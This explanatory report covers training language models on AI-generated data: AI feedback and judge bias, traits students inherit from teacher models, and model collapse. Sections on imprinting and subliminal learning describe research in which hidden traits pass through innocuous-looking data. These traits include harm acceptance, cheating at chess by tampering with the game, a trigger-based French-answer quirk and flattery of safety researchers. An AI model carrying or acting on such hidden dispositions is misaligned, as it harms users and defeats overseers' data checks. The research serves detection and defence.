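The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so hiding the models' names wouldn't solve the problem. Style seems to matter more. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Correcting a judge's scores with a separate set of examples also reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. A developer can lower the risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the teacher, although Kohli's results suggest the two may still share errors.

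### Models trained on human and AI feedback

Lee and colleagues at Google compared RLAIF with RLHF. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* reports that people showed no statistically significant preference between the resulting models' summaries or helpful replies. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the RLAIF model a 53% win rate on summaries, and credits AI feedback's consistency and freedom from fatigue. These results are good evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on these two fairly simple tasks, but they don't separate the effect of consistency from other possible causes.

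By contrast, human checking helped far more than language models alone did in Liu and colleagues' filtering experiment for Skywork, perhaps partly because of the tools the annotators used. Giving the models similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9 points over plain model labelling, so a modest amount of careful human work made the cheap labels more useful.

Model judges can also make an improvement look larger than it does to people. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four model judges preferred a newly trained model to its starting version on 63.3% of prompts and preferred the old version on 13.3%. For people, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%, with many more ties. Excluding ties, the new model won 83% of the time with model judges and 85% with people, so they agreed about which model was better. The human evaluation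 was small and used non-experts.

### Dividing the work

*Constitutional AI* divided the work by subject, with people judging helpfulness and a model judging harm. Another approach is to send people only the doubtful items. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label all the comparisons, trains a reward model on them, and uses that model to select labels for people to correct. Skywork similarly concentrates its model labelling on comparisons like those its reward model gets wrong or is less sure about. A program retrieves eight similar comparisons for labelling when the reward model gets a human-checked one wrong, four when it is right with 60% confidence, and one when it is right with 90% confidence.

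Selecting doubtful items for human review saves money only if the models' doubt predicts error well. In Kohli's MNLI test, the models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and sending all of those to people would still leave about 29 errors among the rest. People therefore also need to check a random sample of confident labels.

When the model judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares new answers to a prompt, its input includes annotations that people wrote about two earlier answers to the same prompt. The researchers also trained a reward model on all the annotations. This model can score answers to prompts that nobody has annotated.

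When a model suggests labels for people to correct, its suggestions can change what people choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to identify 20 themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, while others saw them already highlighted.

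When workers did not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the themes it had suggested. When they did see them, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, even when they knew that the suggestions came from AI. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 in one version. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions but took 66–79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them, although some of the extra time was spent rating the suggestions.

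The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of labels using F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. It scored 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The assisted labels were no longer an independent test of GPT-4, though they weren't necessarily worse, since GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had missed. Specialists might resist poor suggestions better than crowd workers did.

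For the lease job, a model could label all 1,000 comparisons for about $40 at Tülu 3's rate. People could then judge a random 100 for $2,500, without seeing the model's labels. If they found that the model repeatedly failed to apply the month-end rule, the developer could add the rule to the model's instructions and relabel the whole set for another $40.

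## What a model inherits from the model that wrote its data

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can learn things its developer didn't intend. Some of these, such as a wrong date or a needless refusal, are visible in a single example. Social bias and habits of style become visible only in counts across thousands of examples. Since 2025, researchers have also found traits that pass to the student through data in which neither people nor models could detect them.

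### Errors a reader could find

If a teacher model gives the wrong end date for a lease, anyone can catch the mistake by counting the days. If it refuses one in ten lease questions because it treats them as requests for legal advice, a search for phrases such as "I can't give legal advice" will find most of the refusals. If nobody checks for these refusals, the student model learns to refuse such questions too.

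A student may copy only part of its teacher's error. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted errors in teachers and then used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. One teacher put the same invented ID into 18.5% of its lists. With one version of the method, the student learned to depart from the real ID at that point, but not to write the invented one. It could practise the rest of the invented ID only after writing the first wrong token itself.

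A verifier can remove errors like these, unless it misses the same mistakes the teacher makes. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) gives an example from image generation. The researchers asked a teacher for pictures of one object on top of another, and a program checked the objects' positions. A later audit of 119 pictures that passed found 40 in which the upper object floated in mid-air. Students trained on pictures that passed this check scored 85–89% on a test of whether objects touch. With a teacher that rarely made the mistake, the same check did no harm, and that teacher's students scored about 97%.

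Some student models identify themselves as their teacher. *Just Ask* (2026) examined 41 models and found that 11 named another organisation as their developer, most often OpenAI. This is only a clue to where their data came from, because a model can also hallucinate an identity. A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled from another. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that Phi-4 did not show the most identity confusion, even though Microsoft designed it to learn from GPT. The paper suggests that Phi-4's developers had curated the data about its identity.

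### Why more answers from the same teacher don't help

Suppose a teacher estimates a tenant's heating bill. Its estimates are $30 too high on average, with random errors of about $100 either way, and the student learns the average of n estimates. The student's expected squared error is then

error² = bias² + (random error)² / n

The student's typical error is √(900 + 100) ≈ $32 with 100 estimates and √(900 + 1) ≈ $30 with 10,000. The extra data removes nearly all the random error and none of the bias. Likewise, if a teacher always forgets the month-end rule, training on more of its answers only reinforces that mistake in the student.

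In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove that, for one family of statistical models, the error of a student that matches a biased teacher stays above a fixed level, however large the sample. They propose having the teacher predict the student's errors on examples with known answers, then using those predictions to correct the student. This reduces the effect of the teacher's bias, but it needs some real answers, and they tested it on simulated data and images, not on language models.

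### Habits that show only in bulk

In 2025 OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A single mention is harmless, so nobody reading one example would have removed it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets it audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing the creature words. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. But the habit also spread to answers written without the personality. OpenAI then found many goblin mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and explains that reusing a model's own outputs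 as training data can reinforce such a habit. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The account is convincing about where the habit began, but OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the goblin examples, so it is unknown how much the data contributed.

Social bias can go unnoticed in the same way. A teacher might write 1,000 stories about lease disputes and make the landlord a man in 75% of them, though no single story would be objectionable. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) tests students of biased teachers with questions that have no right answer, such as who would make a more effective leader, and includes "unknown" among the options. One stereotyped answer means little, but a consistent pattern across many questions is evidence of bias.

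A student can also exaggerate its teacher's bias, a risk that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls bias amplification. Temperature is one possible cause. If the student learns the 75% figure exactly but runs at a temperature of 0.5, it squares each probability before picking, so the landlord is a man 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90% of the time.

A model's style can suggest which model wrote its training data. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked leading models to name the developer behind each text. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One of them had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, an earlier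 release.

These results fit Anthropic's accusation that rivals trained on Claude's outputs, but a detector may also attribute an unfamiliar style to a familiar developer. Desai and colleagues think this explains most cases where detectors attributed other open models' texts to Claude. The evidence is more persuasive for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 because the detectors found specific habits of Claude's in their texts, such as dry wit, and a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. But style can't show whether a developer collected Claude's answers directly or trained on web pages Claude had written.

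Using a single teacher model also narrows the range of the student model's training data. Tripto and colleagues found gaps in the YouTube comments written by one model that nobody could notice by reading a single comment.

### Correct answers that carry a disposition

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether training on ordinary, correct answers can change how a student model behaves in unrelated situations. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people and the other less willing. Both versions and the original then answered science and technology questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers.

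In the test, the students acted as workplace agents and had to choose between meeting an objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-avoiding version or its student | Harm-accepting version or its student | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 56.3% | 24.9% | 31.4 |
| Student (Qwen2.5-7B) | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
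| Student (Granite-4.1-8B) | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |

The students reproduced roughly three quarters or more of the difference between their teachers, although the training answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Granite comes from a different company than Qwen, so the effect doesn't require closely related models. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and Granite students of those teachers hardly differed from each other.

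Part of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have continued the same text differently. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap fell to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. Banning suspicious words would not work as well, because the words at those positions were ordinary ones, such as "how" and "hold", that mattered only in some places.

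### Owls in the numbers

Number sequences contain even less for a reader to inspect. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that these too can carry a teacher's traits. Their experiment, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, works like this:

1. The researchers instruct a model to prefer owls. This is the teacher.
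2. They give it short lists of numbers and have it continue them.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what is left. This is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Traits also passed through code and mathematical reasoning. When the teacher tended to give harmful answers, so did the student, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither language models nor the researchers, who read many examples, could reliably detect the traits in the data.

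The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different models. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not affect a Qwen student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both began from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Cloud and colleagues concluded that the numbers contain model-specific patterns, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why.

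A toy model with two weights illustrates the idea. Its response to any number prompt is the sum of the weights, which start at 1 and 2, so it outputs 3. Training it to prefer owls raises the second weight to 3, and this new model, the teacher, outputs 4. A student with the original weights must raise its output from 3 to 4 to match the teacher. Gradient descent, the standard training method, raises both weights equally, to 1.5 and 2.5. The student's second weight has made half the change that owl training produced, although the data contained no mention of owls. A different model with weights of 4 and 2 outputs 6. Training it to match the teacher lowers its weights to 3 and 1, so its second weight moves away from the teacher's.

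The theorem covers large networks too. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't determine how far the student will move over a full training run, and it doesn't rule out transfer between different models.

### When the effect appears

In March 2026, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu) extended the finding from numbers to ordinary prose. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher paraphrased 1,000 sentences, most of them about subjects such as microscopes. One model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second model checked the accepted ones and disagreed with about 2%. Students trained on a dolphin-preferring teacher's paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher.

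Faithful paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points even when the original sentences insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so repeated mention of dolphins was not the cause. The results varied between animals. In the main test, preference rose by 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, with no statistically significant gain for owls. No person checked the full set of paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

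In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (June 2026) argued that the effect is fragile. Many experiments fine-tune models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter added to them. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can change the weights in. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at low and high ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

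The effect also depended on context. A student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) named wolves up to 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt. Without the prompt, it named them about 13% of the time, not far above the original model's 9%. Turning off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed most of the effect.

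*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that neither LoRA nor a shared starting point is necessary for a preference to pass from one model to another. The experiments used Pythia, a family of small models released in versions with different training histories. Full fine-tuning passed on a preference in a model with 160 million parameters. Preferences also passed between models that differed in starting weights, pre-training data, size or design, though usually much more weakly than between copies of the same model.

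| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The medians leave out every run that failed to beat all the controls, so they overstate the transfer between a typical pair of different models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general use of language. Still, far more runs succeeded than chance would produce, which shows that transfer is possible without a shared starting point. This result doesn't contradict the theorem,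 which gives one condition under which a student moves towards its teacher and doesn't rule out others.

On-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, narrowed the difference. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the teacher passed on more than a teacher built from the student's own base model did. The teacher's probabilities can include a raised probability for "bear" even where the text contains no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculations, transfer fell sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost disappeared. Much of this inheritance can therefore be detected by inspecting the probabilities but not by reading the text.

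A November paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the disagreement about LoRA. Feng and colleagues point out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 number sequences, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

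Repeating a small dataset 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new sequences. The researchers suggest that a student with few examples can memorise them, while one with many has to find a simple pattern that produces them all, such as a preference for cats. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the finding about quantity is firmer. It means that buying more data from the same teacher can strengthen a hidden trait and can also fail to remove a visible error.

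### How far the finding reaches

A model can pass a preference to another model through data that looks unrelated to that preference. Several groups have reproduced the effect in different models, and full fine-tuning can produce it. Transfer through written text is much stronger when both models started from the same model. A shared starting model is common in practice. For example, DeepSeek's R1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra both learned partly from other versions of themselves.

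The size of the risk is much less certain. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters and from tests of favourite animals, which researchers choose because they are easy to measure. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits in models with up to 35 billion parameters. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's.

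Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on the numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These traits are more worrying than a preference for owls, but the researchers had planted them deliberately, and every student shared its teacher's base model. Transfer was always partial, and one skill transferred only when the student was given the teacher's probabilities.

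Replacing text with scores doesn't necessarily prevent a model from inheriting traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through the scores a model judge gives during reinforcement learning. It reports no detected transfer when the judge came from a different model.

A content check is still useful because it catches false dates, refusals and mentions of goblins, but a clean result can't show that a dataset is free of its teacher's traits. Some traits that seem to leave no trace in the data may only have escaped the first filter. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher's preference passed between different models through filtered answers to everyday instructions. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle signs of the preference in those answers, which people and models could often identify by reading them.

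### Mixing teachers and recording them

Using several teachers helps most with errors that they don't share. If five teachers each write a fifth of the answers and only one forgets the month-end rule, four in five answers about that rule are right. Mixing also increases variety, up to a point. Suppose two answers from the same model have an average similarity of 0.6, and two from different models have 0.5. For k models used equally, the average similarity is

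0.6 / k + 0.5 × (1 − 1/k)

The average similarity between answers is 0.6 with one teacher, 0.52 with five and about 0.51 with fifteen. It can never fall below 0.5, which would still be too high to match people's answers if theirs had an average similarity of 0.4. The teachers' origins also matter, and a developer who combines Claude with Kimi K3 may get less variety than they would expect from two differently named models.

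Having another model rewrite the answers is a less reliable defence. In Tang and Yen's experiments, the difference between the two teachers' students remained after rewriting, and the rewriting model could add its own tendencies.

Inspecting training data may not show which traits a model will pick up from it, so Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also examine where models and their training data came from. A useful record would name the exact version of the teacher, the model it started from, its system prompt and the filters applied to its answers. With that record, a developer who later discovers a fault in a teacher can find every dataset it generated.

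When no record exists, statistical tests can sometimes identify the teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that comparing the wording of a student's answers with each candidate teacher's was not enough, but more abstract sentence patterns were fairly informative. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a student with its pre-distillation version, and tests the method with ten possible teachers. Clean test cases were hard to find because many leading models may already have learned from one another. A test that picks one teacher from a list can also go wrong if the real teacher is not on it.

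### Testing the teacher and the student

Testing a teacher model before it writes data can reveal an obvious fault, but it doesn't fully predict what the teacher will pass on to models trained on that data. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents expressing a preference for bears. When the statements of preference came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased but passed on much less of the bias.

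Questioning a student model may give further evidence about its teacher. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), students of teachers with planted quirks often described something close to the quirk when asked about their own behaviour. One teacher gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and its student often said it did this for any AI safety researcher. Such answers can help investigators decide what to look for, but they don't reliably identify the exact fault.

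A more direct approach is to train two student models on the same prompts, one with the teacher's answers and one with answers from a trusted model, and compare how they behave. The tests need to be broad. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student could shift more towards a colour similar to its teacher's favourite than towards the favourite itself. Some of the student models in Feng and colleagues' work answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. The wolf results suggest testing both with the system prompt used in training and with others.

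If a student was trained with LoRA, a developer may be able to examine its weights instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that uses the adapter to identify acquired traits without access to the training data.

Later safety training can reduce an inherited fault without removing it. Tang and Yen found that preference training made students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples instead lowered harm avoidance.

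The trial also has to resemble the final training run. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 number sequences barely affected students with high-rank adapters, while 500,000 from the same kind of teacher gave them a strong preference. A developer who tests a small sample before ordering the full dataset could see no problem and still train the trait into the finished model.

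## What repeated training on model output does

A student model can become the next teacher, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. After many such rounds, faults that hardly matter in one generation might build up. Researchers call this model collapse, but they don't all use the term in the same way.

### What counts as collapse

In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. The most common concern rare cases, variance and error.

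Rare cases disappear through chance in sampling. Suppose one in 5,000 lease questions is about a tenancy inherited from a relative. A model that reproduces this rate exactly and writes 10,000 questions will write two of these on average, but it has a 14% chance of writing none. If it writes none, a successor trained only on its questions would have no examples of the subject, so it couldn't reproduce them for later models.

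Under another definition, collapse means variance shrinks towards zero, so outputs become more alike. Under a third, it means the model gets worse at predicting real data. Some researchers count any rise in error as collapse, while others count only a rise that continues without limit.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, thought it showed that collapse could be avoided. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

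### A hundred rounds with a normal distribution

The simplest case is a series of normal distributions, each defined by only a mean and a variance. The first is fitted to 100 real data points, and each later one is fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the one before it.

Numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean. The maximum-likelihood estimate of variance, which divides the sum of squared distances by 100, is therefore 1% too low on average. After t rounds,

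expected variance = 0.99^t × original variance

The expected variance is 90% of the original after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. Even so, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability one. This happens because the random changes multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, but in a few it grows enough to keep the average constant.

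| Variance left after 100 rounds | Average of many runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by 100 | 37% | 13% |
| Dividing by 99 | 100% | 36% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a definition of model collapse should describe what happens in a single run, because nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results. By that standard, the median result is more informative than the average.

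The mean also drifts, because each fit misses the previous mean by about a tenth of a standard deviation in a random direction. With the unbiased variance estimate, the mean's root-mean-square distance from the true mean after 100 rounds is one original standard deviation.

### The argument that collapse is inevitable

The best-known version of the argument comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call the process "inevitable, even for cases with almost ideal conditions for long-term learning". Their argument has three premises:

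1. Each generation trains only on the output of the one before.
2. Nothing from outside corrects that output.
3. Each generation adds errors, and these accumulate.

If the first two premises hold, information lost in one generation cannot come back. The third premise means that every generation loses some information. Errors arise because samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training is imperfect. Finite samples alone are enough to cause loss, as the normal distribution shows.

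For that case, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts. The vanishing variance contributes only a limited amount.

The language-model experiment in the same paper gives weaker support. The researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter OPT model on a standard text collection, then trained each later generation on the previous one's continuations of the original passages. The ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

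Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at first, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues it then fell and settled 12.5–50% above the first model's level. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The experiment also used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, to generate text. Beam search would reduce variety even with a perfect model, so it may account for some of the narrowing.

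### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues dropped the first premise. In their version, each new batch of synthetic data joins the original data and all earlier batches instead of replacing them. They compared the two policies in linear regression, where a model estimates a set of coefficients from noisy examples. If c is the first model's expected error, the nth model's error is

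replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because its terms shrink quickly. When the ith batch arrives, it makes up only 1/i of the data, so its new noise moves the estimate by 1/i as much as it would alone. Squaring that gives the term 1/i².

| Data for the 100th model | Error, if the first model's is 1 |
|---|---|
| One batch from the previous model | 100 |
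| A hundred batches' worth, all from the previous model | About 5.2 |
| The original data and every batch since | About 1.6 |

In the middle row, more data slows the growth in error, but without the original data the error still has no upper limit. In the last row, the error is bounded but ends up 64% higher than it began. In this setting, accumulating synthetic data limits the harm but doesn't improve the model.

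The researchers also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Test error rose in every configuration when they replaced the original stories with model output, and stayed level or fell when they added model output to the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping data from the same source as the test set was enough to get this benefit, even though people had not written it.

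Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Error kept rising, though slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Keeping the original data can therefore prevent runaway error but still allow uncommon details to disappear.

Barzilai and Shamir extended the theory beyond linear regression in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025). They proved that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero, provided some standard statistical assumptions hold. Without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily quickly. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies the same question for the normal distribution, with some real samples mixed into each round.

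*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the bound, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

### Whether the feared scenario matches practice

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, because existing web data remains available after a model is trained and developers have been using larger and better-filtered datasets. They conclude that accumulating synthetic data will not make error grow catastrophically or without limit. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent.

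One estimate of how long collapse would take uses a simple model that repeatedly resamples its data. The expected number of rounds until only one kind of item remains is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. By this estimate, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse.

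This is good evidence against total collapse but weak evidence about rare cases, which can disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of rare cases, often harming particular groups of people, and say that nobody knows how much will be lost.

Large-scale tests have mostly covered a single round of training on model output. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which reports on more than 1,000 models, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found that with large datasets, mixing one third rephrased web pages with two thirds ordinary ones let models reach the same error five to ten times faster. Rephrased text showed no sign of causing collapse. Model-written textbook-style text, produced from scratch, did worse, in a pattern that collapse theory predicts. Rephrasing keeps the content of a human source, which may explain the difference.

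These arguments are about pre-training. Post-training datasets are much smaller, so rare cases can vanish sooner, and a developer can easily replace a whole dataset with a new model's output. But developers rarely use that output unfiltered in post-training.

### When checking answers lowers error

Tests, judges and people can add information that the model lacks, and the second premise then no longer holds. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a new model on arithmetic answers written by an earlier one. The new model was less accurate than the earlier one even when it was trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as much data as the earlier model had been trained on. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the new model's accuracy.

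Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, worked out when checking a model's output before retraining on it helps in linear regression. A model learns from real examples and generates answers to new questions, with some random spread. A verifier with access to the truth accepts only answers within a fixed tolerance of it, and the model retrains on those. Without the verifier, retraining keeps all of the original model's error and adds sampling noise.

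With the verifier, if the spread is at least as large as the model's typical error and the tolerance is smaller than the spread, the new error is roughly

inherited error × (tolerance / spread)⁴ + d × tolerance × spread / m

where d is the number of coefficients and m is the number of generated answers. Ignoring constant factors, a tolerance of half the spread cuts the inherited error to a sixteenth. This works because some of the varied answers land near the truth by chance, and the verifier keeps those.

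Checking barely helps if the spread of the model's answers is much smaller than both the tolerance and the model's error. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time, so the verifier mostly accepts questions the model could already answer. Some randomness in generation is therefore useful, but too much adds noise.

Strictness has a cost because halving a tight tolerance also halves the number of accepted answers. When retraining updates every coefficient, stricter checking still wins in this range, provided enough answers pass. When it updates only some, errors in the frozen ones act as extra noise, and averaging out that noise takes data. The part of the error that depends on sample size is then proportional to

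tolerance + (number of frozen coefficients / number of real examples) / tolerance

With 10 frozen coefficients and 2,000 real examples, this gives about 0.23 at a tolerance of 0.2, 0.14 at 0.07 and 0.27 at 0.02. The strictest tolerance is the worst of the three because it leaves so little data.

Sheen and Zhou tested the theory on pairs of sentences that people had scored for similarity. The verifier compared 32,000 generated scores with the human ones. Error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance, even when retraining updated every coefficient. But when they fixed the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a tight tolerance did best, which suggests that it had done worse before largely because it left less data. The experiment is more useful as a test of the theory than as a training method, because a developer who had all those human scores could simply train on them.

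The benefit can build over repeated rounds. If the tolerance is tight enough relative to the spread, the inherited part of the squared error shrinks each round by a factor of at least

2 × (tolerance / spread)⁴ / 9

Sampling noise leaves some error that further rounds cannot remove. A loose tolerance also slows progress. When the tolerance is ten times the spread, it takes on the order of 100 rounds to cut the initial error by a fixed proportion.

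### How a biased verifier steers the model

Sheen and Zhou assume an unbiased verifier, but real judges often favour length or a familiar style. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers that accept answers close to their own, possibly mistaken, idea of the truth. They proved that repeated retraining moves the model towards that idea, even if it is wrong. Stricter selection speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

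Suppose the ideal answer to a lease question is 100 words long and the model's typical answer starts at 80. Each round of selection halves the gap between the model's typical length and the length the judge favours. The table shows how many words the model's typical answer is from the ideal.

| Round | Judge favours 100 words | Judge favours 110 | Judge favours 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
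| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 28.4 |
| Long run | 0 | 10 | 30 |

A model trained with the slightly biased judge improves at first, then loses part of the gain, while one trained with the strongly biased judge ends up worse than it started. After one round, though, both biased judges look better than the unbiased one, so a developer who tested only then would choose the wrong judge.

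Yi and colleagues saw the predicted drift in a 60-round regression simulation. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated best. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. The improvement therefore depended on the real data used to train the verifier.

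Even an accurate judge can narrow a model's output. Yi and colleagues cite a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that repeatedly selecting answers by reward concentrates a model on the highest-scoring ones and reduces variety. For example, suppose a model writes short and long answers equally often, and a judge prefers the short one in 60% of mixed pairs, as the public does. If the model writes answers in pairs and trains on the winner of each pair, short answers make up 74% of its output after five rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

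### Repeated rounds in language models

Yi and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model, to summarise news articles over 15 rounds. In each round, the model summarised the training articles and then trained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its score on new articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. When the model trained on its summaries without selection, the score fluctuated around its starting level, with no visible collapse.

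This verifier had unusually good information because it used the human summaries, and the test used the same word-overlap measure as the selection. The researchers reported no measure of variety, so the summaries may have become more alike while their scores improved.

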